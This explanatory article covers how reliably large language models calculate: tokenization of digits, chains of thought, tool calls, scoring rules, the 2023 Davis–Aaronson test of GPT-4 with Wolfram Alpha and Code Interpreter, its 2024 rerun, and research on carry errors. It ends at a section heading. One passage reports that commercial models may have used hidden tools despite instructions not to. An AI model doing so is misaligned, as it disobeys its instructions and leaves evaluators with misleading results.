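# How reliable large language models are at calculation: very large and very small numbers, multi-step problems, and nonsensical tool outputs

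## What happens when a language model calculates?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Such models power chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and people ask them for numbers as well as words, such as a loan repayment or a drug dose for a small child. Most of the numbers are right, but a wrong one usually looks just like a right one. In 2023, the computer scientists Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson gave GPT-4 two calculation tools and found that it still had trouble with very large and very small numbers, problems that combine several kinds of calculation, and tool outputs that made no sense.

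A pocket calculator runs a fixed algorithm. Its designers built the rules for adding and multiplying digits into a circuit, which applies them to any two numbers that fit on the display. The same inputs always give the same result, and the maker can list the device's limits in the manual.

A language model is not built with a circuit for arithmetic. It reads and writes text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or groups of digits. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one of the likely tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train the model by adjusting its parameters, billions of internal numbers, until its predictions match a huge body of text. Any skill at arithmetic has to come from this training or from later training. In *Towards a Science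 of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set the randomness to zero wherever a model allowed it, but the same model would still complete a task on one run and fail it on the next. They attributed the remaining variation to causes such as rounding in the hardware and the load on the servers.

Numbers get no special treatment in this process. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) gives the example of a system that keeps 12345 as one token but splits 12346 into 123 and 46. Other systems are more regular. Qwen models split a number into single digits, while Llama 3 takes up to three digits at a time, so 4738 becomes 473 and 8.

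A language model asked to calculate 4,738 × 62 can answer at once, write out the steps, or call a tool. The exact answer is 293,756, and a rough estimate is 5,000 × 60, or 3 × 10^5.

### Answering at once

Here the model writes the digits straight after the equals sign. Each token takes one pass through the network, with a fixed amount of computation, so the model has to do the whole multiplication in the few passes that produce the answer. Writing from left to right makes this harder, because carries move from right to left, which is why people multiply in that direction. The second digit of 293,756 is a 9 only because of a carry from the column to its right, but the model must write the 9 before any of the digits that follow it.

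Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave 16,991 multiplications to five small open models and allowed at most ten tokens for each answer. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% exactly right, but its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 11.6% right on products of a two-digit and a four-digit number. For 4,738 × 62, which is 293,756, a small error might be 293,556 or 296,756, both of which have the right length and a believable beginning. Bolton and colleagues connect the pattern to earlier work on how networks represent numbers, which found separate components for rough size and for precise calculation.

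Large models have the same weakness when they can't write out intermediate steps. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested models on much harder multiplication problems, with up to 15 significant digits. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5 used 21 tokens on a typical problem and got 14.2% of the problems exactly right.

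### Writing out the steps

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. For the example, the steps might be 4,738 × 60 = 284,280, then 4,738 × 2 = 9,476, and then 284,280 + 9,476 = 293,756. Each step is easier than the whole calculation, and its result stays in the text, where the model can read it later. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) breaks multiplication into even smaller steps: multiplying single digits, adding the carry from the previous product, and picking out and joining digits.

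Users once had to ask models to write out intermediate steps. Reasoning models produce long chains of thought by default because developers trained them to, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes the ones that end in a correct answer more likely. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports a small-scale experiment in which models were trained on multiplication texts. Only a minority of the texts, 10% or 25% in two of the runs, included the worked steps. After ordinary next-token training, these models got almost no answers right. Reinforcement learning then raised their accuracy to 100%.

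The gain at full scale is also large. With its reasoning set to maximum, GPT-5 rose from 14.2% to 97.8%, using an average of 8,749 tokens per multiplication. Kreitner and colleagues could not rule out that the commercial models used hidden tools despite instructions not to, so they treat such figures as upper bounds.

Chain-of-thought calculation still depends on the model doing each intermediate sum correctly, as *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out. A partial product may be wrong, or the model may add correct partial products incorrectly. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B multiplied 62 by 79 and wrote down 558 and 4,340, both correct, but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. A model can also work out the right result and then give a different one as its answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found this in 42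 of 132 failures on simple text procedures, most of which were by the smallest models tested.

### Calling a tool

In a tool call, ordinary software does the arithmetic. The model first writes a request in a format that its developers have fixed in advance, such as the name of a calculator and the expression 4738*62, or a few lines of program code. (A solution in the form of a complete program is called an executable representation.) When a program outside the model detects such a request, it pauses the model, runs the calculator or the code, and inserts the result, 293756, into the model's text. The model then goes back to predicting tokens based on the text that now includes this result. It still has to work out what the number measures, in which unit, and whether it answers the question.

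The software makes the multiplication itself about as reliable as it can be, but errors can still occur before or after it. The model may answer directly without using the software. It may also request the wrong calculation, such as 4738*26 instead of the intended product, or multiplication where the problem called for division, and the software will correctly compute what it was given. Kreitner and colleagues object to tools in general because the model has to identify and construct every operation correctly, and because each call adds delay.

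The software often stores numbers as floating-point numbers, which are approximations with a limited number of digits and a limited exponent. This is harmless for 293,756 but can matter a great deal for 10^400. A bug can also cause a silent tool error, which is a wrong result in the normal format with no error message. Even when a correct result is in the text, the model can drop a digit while copying it, read thousands of dollars as dollars, or replace it with its own figure.

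### What counts as a right answer

How often a model calculates correctly depends on how its answers are scored. If the correct answer is 293,756, exact scoring accepts only that number. Tolerance scoring accepts any answer within a chosen relative error, which is the size of the miss divided by the correct answer. An answer of 300,000 is off by 2.1%, so it fails at a tolerance of 1% and passes at 5%. Order-of-magnitude scoring is looser still, and accepts any answer with the same nearest power of ten. An answer of 300,000 passes, but 2,937,560 fails because it has an extra zero after the correct digits.

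In *Large Language Models* (2026), a model whose prompt contained no worked procedure gave three answers that show how much the choice can change a score.

| Problem | Correct | Model's answer | Relative error | Exact | Within 1% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 × 89 | 26,611 | 26,911 | 1.1% | wrong | wrong | right |
| 378 × 64 | 24,192 | 24,072 | 0.5% | wrong | right | right |
| 952 × 76 | 72,352 | 72,352 | 0 | right | right | right |
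| Accuracy | | | | 33% | 67% | 100% |

The small models of Bolton and colleagues would benefit in the same way. If Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers are off by 1.1% on average, at most 22% of them can be off by 5% or more. With a 5% tolerance, the same outputs would therefore score at least 90% instead of 56.4%.

Testers in different fields allow different amounts of error in numerical answers. Tests of chart reading usually allow a relative error of 5%, according to *ChartAgent* (2025), which is reasonable when the task is to judge the height of a bar. The name of a score doesn't always show how much error it allows. The "exact match" score in *AfriEconQA* (2026), a set of questions on World Bank reports, accepts numerical answers within 1% of the correct value.

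The choice of scoring rule can also change how models rank. Ni compared two frontier models from earlier in 2026 on basic number tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than GPT-5.4 on exact answers (82.2% to 76.6%) but slightly lower when single correct digits earned credit (88.2% to 89.5%). *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models on Indian financial regulations, and one model ranked second with zero tolerance for error, fourth with a 0.1% tolerance, and seventh with a 1% tolerance.

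How strict scoring should be depends on the purpose. *WirelessBench* (2026), a test on problems in wireless engineering, scored the same answers with a tolerance and with near-exact matching. Under the stricter scoring, the older model GPT-4o fell from 68.00% to 51.82%, while a system that verified its numbers with tools fell only from 84.64% to 79.05%. Much of GPT-4o's drop came from small imprecisions that an engineer could accept. Exact scoring treats these the same as errors of unit or magnitude, which can be dangerous. Bookkeeping does need exact scoring, because an invoice that is 0.5% off is wrong.

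Answer keys can also be wrong. Experts who audited six physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found that 63% of the supposed model errors they examined came from errors in the benchmarks.

### Capability and reliability

Language models now do research mathematics. Kelly and colleagues cite two results from 2026, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem and a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but observe that the same models can still fail at tasks people find simple. A model that can do such work will usually multiply 4,738 by 62 correctly, but its success with proofs doesn't guarantee it. A search for a proof can include many failed attempts, because checking software rejects them and one success is enough. A calculation for an invoice gets one attempt, and often nobody checks it.

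Bolton and colleagues draw a similar contrast between mathematical discoveries and arithmetic errors, but it is weaker than it sounds. They observed the errors in models with roughly one to three billion parameters and no room to write out intermediate steps, while the discoveries came from far stronger systems.

Capability is whether a model can do a task at all, and reliability is whether it does the task every time. Testers measure both by running the same question repeatedly. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a model gets a question right on five runs out of six, its accuracy on a single try is 83%. Any four of those runs include at least one correct answer, so pass@4 is 100%. But the chance that four runs drawn at random are all correct, pass^4, is only 33%.

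Kelly and colleagues applied this to 18 models without tools, on 544 elementary tasks in groups of four close variants. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% right on a single try. When given 16 tries per group, four on each variant, it got at least one right in every group and all 16 right in 92.4% of groups. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all 16 had to be right; refusals to answer accounted for about four of those points.

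GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds on 97.8% of tries, and its errors are concentrated on the same few prompts. If the errors were random, the chance of 16 successes in a row would be only about 70% (0.978^16). The actual rate is much higher. This concentration makes the model more predictable, but it also makes asking again a poor check, because the second answer to a question it often gets wrong will probably be wrong too.

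These figures don't measure how often models get arithmetic wrong, because Kelly and colleagues chose tasks on which earlier models had failed, only three of the 136 groups are plain arithmetic, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. On the 40 groups of mathematical and rule-following tasks, the nine best models got all 16 tries right between 83.3% and 98.3% of the time. Reasoning makes a large difference on these groups, with Gemini 4 Carbon scoring 97.5% at high reasoning effort and 55.1% at low.

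For someone who relies on a calculated number, the chance of an unnoticed error matters more than average accuracy. That chance is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that no check catches. If a model gets two answers in a hundred wrong and checks catch nine out of ten of those errors, two wrong answers per thousand go unnoticed. With a model that errs half as often but whose answers nobody checks, ten per thousand go unnoticed, even though its average accuracy is higher.

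*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) treats performance that looks adequate but is unstable as a distinct kind of failure, subtler than inability. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) applies a stricter standard by looking for the hardest set of problems on which a model makes no mistakes.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on whole tasks that involved using tools. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but reliability rose only slightly. In simulated customer service, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The models' stated confidence moved closer to their average success rate. On general assistant tasks, however, it became no more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, and in some of the newest models it became less useful.

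## What did the 2023 test of GPT-4 with calculation tools find?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and announced nine days later that the model would support plug-ins, which connect it to outside software. That summer, Davis and Aaronson tested GPT-4 with two plug-ins on 105 science and mathematics problems of their own (*Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, 2023). One plug-in sent requests to Wolfram Alpha, a program that does exact and symbolic mathematics and looks up facts in large databases. It accepts formulas and a limited range of English. The other, Code Interpreter, let GPT-4 write and run Python programs.

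Of the two testers, Aaronson was on leave at OpenAI and excited about what language models could soon do, while Davis often doubted the company's claims. Aaronson calls their work an "adversarial collaboration" in *Testing GPT-4 with math plugins*.

The two testers wrote the problems and answers before either of them had used GPT-4 with a plug-in, and ran the tests between June 28 and August 2, 2023. Code Interpreter came out in the middle of the project, so they also gave it the problems they had already tried with Wolfram Alpha. They started a new chat session for nearly every problem, which kept one answer from influencing the next.

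### The problems and the scores

Davis wrote the 32 "Arbitrary Numerical" problems, which combine fairly elementary science with tedious calculation. One asks for the mass of chlorine gas in a triangular prism at the freezing point of mercury and a pressure of two atmospheres. In *"Arbitrary Numerical" Science Problems* (2024), an annotated record of the outputs, Davis and Aaronson normally accepted an answer to these problems if it was within 1% of the correct value.

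Davis also wrote the 53 "Calculation-Free" questions, which a person with an atlas and an encyclopedia could answer without a calculator. Some are about what an astronaut on the Moon would see during an eclipse, or whether a satellite could follow a certain orbit. Others require a list of events in date order.

Aaronson's 20 "Motivated Numerical" problems are the kind that a curious person might bring up in conversation. Aaronson wrote one of them on a flight between New York and Tel Aviv: how much time would the plane save if it could go straight through a tunnel in the Earth? (About 50 minutes.)

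| Set | Problems | With Wolfram Alpha | With Code Interpreter | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary Numerical | 32 | 8.25 | 10 | – |
| Calculation-Free | 53 | 30.7 | 34.2 | 22.6 |
| Motivated Numerical | 20 | 14.3 | 13.8 | – |

GPT-4 scored a total of 53.25 out of 105 with Wolfram Alpha and 58 with Code Interpreter. Neither tool was clearly better, and each version solved problems that the other got wrong. Davis and Aaronson guessed that a middling undergraduate would do about as well, but they tested no students. They also found that GPT-4 solved some problems that would challenge strong students and failed on others that should be easy for high school students.

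The marking partly explains the gap between scores of about 30% on Davis's numerical problems and about 70% on Aaronson's. Several of Aaronson's questions call for estimates, so very different answers could both be right. One version estimated that cosmic rays cause 876 errors in a laptop over its lifetime, the other estimated 1,920, and both got full marks.

The testers were also sometimes generous on Davis's set. One problem asks how much helium a gram of radium-223 produces in a week. The answer key has 0.0248 grams, and both versions answered 0.0062 grams, a quarter of that. A program comparing the answers with the key would have marked both wrong, but the testers gave both full marks. With Code Interpreter, GPT-4 counted only the first step of the decay, which the testers accepted as a reasonable reading of the question. With Wolfram Alpha, it found all four steps that release helium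 but then left out a factor of four. Davis gave it credit because the question's author had not realised there were four such steps until seeing this answer.

### What the tools added

Without a tool, GPT-4 often chose the right formula and then calculated badly. Asked for the gravitational force between a gold shell and a copper shell, it wrote correct formulas but gave an answer about 8,000 times too small. Another problem asks for the difference between 10! and its estimate from Stirling's approximation, a formula for estimating factorials. The answer is about 30,104. Aaronson and Davis (2023), in *"Motivated" Numerical Science Problems*, report that GPT-4 got 10! right but calculated the approximation as 476,881 instead of 3,598,696, so its answer was more than three million. With either tool, it solved both problems.

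Davis and Aaronson were confident that the plug-ins made GPT-4 much stronger, though they ran only a few problems without them. They contrast their result with that of Wang and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 the same summer on SciBench, a set of 695 problems, and found that asking it to write code for Wolfram's software lowered its scores. Wang and colleagues used their own prompts instead of the official plug-in, which Davis and Aaronson think made a substantial difference.

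Gary Marcus reports in *Getting GPT to work with external tools is harder than you think* that, with either plug-in, GPT-4 could reliably do simple calculations, such as multiplying two eight-digit numbers or evaluating a definite integral, but still could not reliably solve word problems.

### Interface failures

GPT-4 sometimes could not put a problem into a form that got a useful answer from the tool. Davis and Aaronson called these "interface" failures and considered fixing them a central challenge in making the model reliable for college-level calculation.

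One problem asks for the distance, in astronomical units, between two stars of 5 and 10 solar masses that orbit each other every four years. An astronomical unit is the average distance between the Earth and the Sun, about 1.496 × 10^11 metres. GPT-4 chose the right law, and Wolfram Alpha returned the correct distance of about 9.29 × 10^11 metres. GPT-4 then only had to divide by 1.496 × 10^11 to get 6.21, but it never managed this conversion, despite calling Wolfram Alpha eight times. It still got three quarters of a point because Aaronson favoured generous partial credit, as for a human student, when the last step of a hard calculation went wrong. With Code Interpreter, GPT-4 answered in the right unit but put an unnecessary factor of 2 into the formula, so it got 12.43 and received no credit.

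GPT-4 also had trouble with a correct but nearly unusable reply from Wolfram Alpha. Aaronson asked for the probability that a random 100 × 100 matrix of zeros and ones has an inverse, in a number system where 1 + 1 = 0. The answer is about 0.289. Wolfram Alpha returned an exact fraction with 1,521 digits above the line and 1,522 below. Instead of asking for a decimal, GPT-4 shortened the fraction to 4.59 × 10^301 divided by 1.59 × 10^302. Both exponents are too small by more than 1,200, but the errors cancel and the ratio is right. GPT-4 then wrongly described the probability as a very small number, close to zero.

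The paper lists the matrix problem among its successes and later uses it as an example of a bad interface. Both descriptions fit the output. The answer loses two points out of ten in the annotated record for the remark about a very small number, but it gets full credit in the paper's score table.

In another problem, GPT-4 had to find the probability that a random 100-digit number is prime, which is about 0.4%. It sent Wolfram Alpha a correct formula and got back an unevaluated expression full of 100-digit numbers. It then gave the probability as 1.01 × 10^-22. With Code Interpreter, GPT-4 asked for a decimal value and got the right answer.

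Some requests failed because GPT-4 used variable names that already had a meaning in Wolfram's language. The letter E stands for a mathematical constant, so the software rejected GPT-4's attempt to use it for energy. GPT-4 apologised, changed the name, and made the same mistake again two requests later. On a question about membership in school clubs, seven requests in a row failed, apparently because of similar conflicts.

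GPT-4's longest run of failures came when it tried to find the dates of the Hundred Years' War. Davis and Aaronson (2023), in *"Calculation-Free" Science Problems*, describe a question that asks for eleven events in order of their starting dates. GPT-4 made 40 calls to Wolfram Alpha about the war, with various wordings. Wolfram Alpha kept returning a different conflict, a rivalry between French and English dynasties that it dated from 1159 to 1259. GPT-4 never settled on a date or produced an answer.

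GPT-4 did not need the tool for this, since it gave the correct dates, 1337 to 1453, on the next question without calling a tool. On the question before this one, it had accepted the wrong war, but that did no harm because the question was about durations and the wrong war lasted exactly 100 years.

GPT-4 also did not use the tools on some problems where they would have helped. One problem was to find when the smaller of two bank accounts with different interest rates would overtake the larger. GPT-4 found the right answer, 53 years, with Wolfram Alpha. When it had Code Interpreter, it wrote no code and worked out the balances in its text instead. It mishandled the yearly deposits and stopped after five years because it took $1,449.46 to be more than $1,823.26. On another problem, it made a mistake in rearranging an equation, which the software could have done flawlessly, and calculated that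 the largest asteroid an Olympic high jumper could leap off was 74 kilometres across instead of about 10.

GPT-4 sometimes answered wrongly even when a tool gave it good data. Twelve questions asked whether three cities lie in clockwise or counterclockwise order on a map. With Wolfram Alpha, GPT-4 looked up the coordinates but judged the order itself, and it got five right, one fewer than guessing would give on average. With Code Interpreter, it got nine right without looking anything up.

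### The three weaknesses

Davis and Aaronson qualified their claims about each of the three weaknesses this test is known for. They found the systems "often weak" on problems that combine several calculations of different kinds, such as one about a pendulum whose cord is cut in mid-swing. The systems did best when a single formula was enough, as in finding a satellite's height from the time it takes to complete an orbit.

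The paper's opening summary says the systems "often" have trouble with very large and very small numbers, but its discussion says "sometimes", which fits the results better. GPT-4 failed on the 100-digit primes with one tool and, with the other, gave a probability of zero for two random points lying close together in a huge sphere. But both versions came close on a problem whose answer is 3.2 × 10^-24, losing a fifth of the credit only because they mishandled ties.

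According to the paper, GPT-4 had "some ability" to detect meaningless results from a tool, "but not reliably", and little ability to find the cause or recover. With Code Interpreter, it recognised that a speed faster than light was impossible, but it explained away a result in which a straight tunnel was longer than the route over the Earth's surface.

Poor spatial reasoning was at least as prominent in the results. On the eight questions about eclipses seen from the Moon, GPT-4 got two right in one version and three in the other. It never called a tool for them, and a calculator probably would not have helped.

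### How much the test can support

Davis and Aaronson say their problem sets were "too small and too haphazard" for statistically valid conclusions. They call the scores meaningless in themselves because the choice of problems was arbitrary. Other authors could have written 105 problems of similar difficulty and got quite different totals.

Davis and Aaronson also ran most problems only once with each tool, so luck affected the scores by an unknown amount. For example, they accidentally ran the prime-number problem twice with Code Interpreter, and GPT-4 answered correctly the first time but was off by a factor of 2.3 the second time. Their web page, *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter Plug-ins* (2023), mentions a study by Kumar and Kats that ran 13 introductory problems in vector calculus and electromagnetism ten times each with Code Interpreter. The most frequent answer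 to each problem was correct.

The test is more useful for showing how GPT-4's calculations go wrong than for estimating how often they do. Davis and Aaronson read every output in full and published all of them with comments, so readers can check where a calculation failed. They caution that a model's explanation of an answer may have nothing to do with how it produced that answer. This is less of a problem when GPT-4 used a number from a tool, because both the request and the reply are recorded.

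Two of the problems were faulty. In September 2024, the testers noticed that a question about a moving zinc tetrahedron gave the side length as 2 without a unit, and that their answer to it was wrong by a factor of four. Another question was about phosphorus nuclei but used the chemical symbol for potassium. The testers left the scores unchanged because GPT-4 had made much more serious errors on both.

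Aaronson suspected, without data, that the scores understated how much the tools could help a person who worked with the model, rewording problems and checking whether answers were plausible. The testers' few attempts at this were not encouraging. On a question about drawing numbered cards, both versions calculated the wrong kind of probability. After the testers explained what the question meant, one version answered 1/820 and the other 1/3, but the correct answer is 1/22.

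### The 2024 rerun

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (Davis, 2024) reports its results on the same collection over the following weeks. It solved 24 of the 32 Arbitrary Numerical problems, 48 of the 53 Calculation-Free problems and 18 of the 20 Motivated Numerical problems. Its total was 90 out of 105, compared with 58 for the better of the two GPT-4 versions tested in 2023. Davis does not report any tool calls, so the gain seems to have come from the model's own reasoning.

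Davis scored the model a little generously. He ran only three of the twelve questions about the order of cities and assumed that the model would get the other nine right because it had found a valid method, a formula for the area of a polygon that also gives its direction. He also describes mistakes on the pendulum and bank-account problems but does not count either answer as wrong. If both were marked wrong, the first score would be 22 out of 32.

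Even so, the improvement was large. o1-preview no longer gave wrong answers to the problems about binary stars, 100-digit primes, a random matrix and the Hundred Years' War. Davis rated it at about the level of a strong mathematics or physics student with a calculator and access to Wikipedia.

About ten of the 15 remaining errors involved geometry or spatial reasoning. The model answered questions about eclipses correctly for an astronaut on the near side of the Moon, then gave the same answers for the far side, where the Moon blocks the view of the Earth. It ignored the Earth's rotation in one satellite problem. In a question about the circle through Cairo, Beijing and Moscow, it assumed that the circle was a great circle, the largest that can be drawn on the globe.

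Other errors had different causes. The model listed dates for lunar eclipses and attributed them to NASA, but they bore no relation to NASA's list. It treated two positively charged nuclei as attracting each other. It also dropped a factor of π² in a long entropy calculation, which was one of the few errors that a calculation tool might have prevented.

The problems and their answers had been online for about a year by then, so o1-preview may have seen them in training. Davis doubted that this affected the results much but did not test it. The 15 wrong answers show that the model had not simply memorised the answer key, though it could still have learned parts of it. The faulty zinc problem would have been a useful check, because giving the published answer instead of the correct one would have shown that the model had learned it from the key, but Davis does not report which number o1-preview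 gave.

Nobody can repeat the original experiment exactly. OpenAI ended support for plug-ins in April 2024, and later versions of GPT-4 ran Python code themselves but, as far as Davis knew, could no longer use Wolfram Alpha. As of August 2026, the project's web page lists o1-preview as the only later model tested on the test's questions. A high score from a current model would be hard to interpret, since its developers could have collected the questions and answers at any time in the past three years.

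## How many digits can a model handle without a tool, and why does it fail beyond them?

GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right without a tool, but only 4% of four-digit ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) takes these figures from earlier work by Dziri and colleagues. Later models can handle longer numbers, but they still fail beyond some length, which depends on the operation and on how much the model writes before it answers. Addition is much easier than multiplication. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5 got 76.6% of the additions and subtractions set by Kreitner and colleagues exactly right, but only 14.2% of the multiplications.

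### How models split numbers

The way developers split numbers into tokens affects a model's arithmetic. Google's Gemma 3 and the Qwen models use one token per digit. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. People group digits from the right, as in 1,234,567, so the second group from the right always counts thousands. With GPT-5's grouping, the value of a token depends on how many digits follow it, so 123 means 123 thousand in 123456 but 1.23 million in 1234567.

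In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in GPT-5's additions. They asked Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemma 3 27B and two versions of Gemini 2.5 to add pairs of random numbers of equal length, from one digit to 100, with 100 problems at each length. All six became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. GPT-5's accuracy fell unevenly and was higher whenever the length was a multiple of three, which is when no short token is left over.

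Many of the errors were misalignments, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted left or right. For example, 555,555 plus 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which group digits in threes, most often shifted by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models, which read each digit separately, most often shifted by one. The Gemini and Gemma models made more misalignment errors overall, so reading digits separately does not prevent them.

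These models differ in many other ways, so their results can't isolate the effect of splitting. Kreitner and colleagues came closer by training the same small, 117-million-parameter network several times on the same problems, changing only how it received numbers. It got 78.4% of multiplications exactly right with one token per digit, but only 29.0% with up to three digits per token. A likely reason is that there are only 100 pairs of single digits to learn but a million pairs of three-digit groups. The best result, 97.8%, came from their own method, BitTokens, which puts an entire number into a single token as the 64 bits a computer would use to store it. They have tried BitTokens only on small networks.

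Users can't change an existing model's tokens, but they can use commas to change how it groups digits. According to Bie and colleagues, Singh and Strouse found in 2024 that GPT-4 calculated more accurately when separators forced it to group digits from the right.

### The first digit can depend on the last

Writing a sum from left to right is hardest when its first digit depends on the last digits of the numbers being added. For example, 3,333 + 6,666 is 9,999, but 3,333 + 6,667 is 10,000. To answer the second sum at once, a model has to detect before it writes anything that the units column will produce a carry and that the carry will pass through three columns that each add up to 9. Baeumel and colleagues studied small models that added several three-digit numbers and traced many errors to this inability to anticipate carries across several columns.

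With a chain of thought, a model can avoid the difficulty by adding the columns from the right, as people do on paper, and then copying the digits out in the usual order.

### Waves, helices and separate digits

Developers don't build a place for numbers into a language model, so researchers study the model's internal state to find out how it learned to represent them in training. This state is a long list of values that each layer of the network passes to the next. Bolton and colleagues summarise three main findings.

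Some language models, including GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, represent numbers partly as periodic waves, or Fourier features. Each wave works like a clock hand. A hand that goes round once every ten units points the same way for 3, 13 and 23, so it shows only the last digit. A hand that goes round once every thousand units shows roughly how large a number is, but hardly distinguishes 413 from 414. Several hands together identify the number. In these models, one type of layer used slow waves to approximate the size of the answer, while another used fast waves to work out remainders, such as whether the answer was odd or even.

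Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the shape as a helix, like a spiral staircase on which each number has its own step. They found that models add two numbers by manipulating the helices for those numbers to produce the helix for the sum. Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as a single token.

These descriptions can all be partly true of the same model. Bie and colleagues cite work by Nikankin and colleagues, mainly on Llama models, which found that a single sum activated several independent mechanisms. Each was flawed, but together they made the right answer more likely. Most of this research used small or old models and short numbers, so it may not describe how a model like GPT-5.5 calculates.

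Waves suit addition much better than multiplication. Adding 7 and 5 on the ten-unit clock means turning the hand to 7 and then five units further, which leaves it at 2, the last digit of 12. If E(x) = e^(2πix/10) is the position of the hand for x, then E(x + y) = E(x) × E(y). The same rule holds for every other hand, and each can turn independently.

Kreitner and colleagues proved that multiplication has no such shortcut. The hundreds digit of a product depends on every combination of lower digits, so each wave in the answer depends on many waves in the numbers being multiplied. A network has to turn the waves back into digits, multiply them, handle the carries, and turn the result into waves again. When the researchers trained their small network with FoNE, a number code made entirely of waves, it got 76.7% of additions exactly right but only 16.4% of multiplications. Zhou and colleagues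 designed FoNE by hand, so the result may not carry over fully to the messier representations that large models develop in training. It does offer a reason why the same model can be good at addition and poor at multiplication.

### Why sums are often off by one

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal state of Qwen3-4B, a small model that reads each digit of a number separately, while it added three ten-digit numbers in each of 10,000 problems. The model got about 86% of the digits right, and most of the wrong digits were off by exactly one.

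Their explanation uses a quantity they call the carry potential. A column's carry potential is the sum of the parts of each number to the right of that column, expressed in units of the column. In 123 + 392 + 136, the parts to the right of the hundreds column are 23, 92 and 36. They add up to 151, or 1.51 hundreds, so the carry potential is 1.51. The carry itself is the whole-number part, 1.

The general formula builds the same quantity out of column sums:

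Φ_p = r_(p+1)/10 + r_(p+2)/100 + r_(p+3)/1000 + …

Here Φ_p is the carry potential at position p, counted from the left, and r is the sum of the digits in a column. For the hundreds column of the example, this gives 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51.

| Column | Sum of its digits | Carry potential | Carry | Digit written | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 5 | 1.51 | 1 | 6 | almost none |
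| Tens | 14 | 1.1 | 1 | 5 | 2.3% |
| Units | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

Wen and colleagues propose that the network estimates the carry potential as a continuous quantity and rounds it down when it chooses a digit, whereas someone adding on paper handles only the whole-number carry. They call this noisy quantisation, because quantisation means turning a continuous value into a whole number and the estimate is slightly noisy. If the true potential is 1.51, an estimate of 1.45 or 1.60 still gives a carry of 1. If the true potential is 0.98 and the network estimates 1.01, it adds a carry that doesn't exist, and the digit is one too high.

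The last column of the table comes from their formula for the chance of such an error:

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

δ is the fractional part of the carry potential, σ is the typical size of the noise, and Q(x) is the chance that a normally distributed variable lies more than x standard deviations above its mean. The first term covers carries that the model loses, and the second covers carries that it invents. As the potential rises, the formula predicts many errors near each whole number and almost none halfway between, so the graph looks like a row of bathtubs. The errors of Qwen3-4B had this shape. The best fit put the noise at about 0.05, with an R² of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

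With noise of that size, the model would get the first digit of 3,333 + 6,667 right little more than half the time, because the carry potential of the thousands column is exactly 1 for that sum and 0.999 for 3,333 + 6,666. The noise may well be smaller on such short sums, since the estimate of 0.05 comes from much longer ones.

A good fit doesn't prove that the network works this way, so the researchers also pushed its internal state in the direction that separates a lower carry from a higher one, and the model's digit changed. States close to a boundary flipped after a push of about 0.1 or 0.3, while stable states needed about 0.5 on the same scale.

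They also trained probes, small classifiers that read a value from the model's internal state. They raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6% by overriding the digit the model was about to write whenever it was inconsistent with the probes' readings. When they combined the probe's reading of the column sum with the true carry, 96.0% of the digits were right, compared with only 90.5% when they combined the true column sum with the probe's reading of the carry. The model adds the digits within a column well but is much less reliable at tracking the carry from the column to the right.

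Larger models make the same kind of mistake. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were what Bie and colleagues call "close carry" errors, in which a model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. If a column adds up to 9, including any carry into it, the carry potential of the column to its left is between 0.9 and 1. If it adds up to 10, the potential is between 1 and 1.1. Noisy quantisation predicts the most errors at these values.

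Close-carry errors also seem to be largely independent of one another. If a model fails on each close carry with probability p, it gets all n of them right with probability (1 − p)^n, so errors that are rare in everyday sums can be common in very long ones. About a fifth of all columns produce a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has around 15. A model that fails on 1% of close carries would get 86% of such sums right, and one that fails on 5% would get 46% right.

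The noise account doesn't cover misalignments, which were the larger share of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors. Together, the two kinds of error explain 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's, but only 62.9% of GPT-5's.

### Why products go wrong differently

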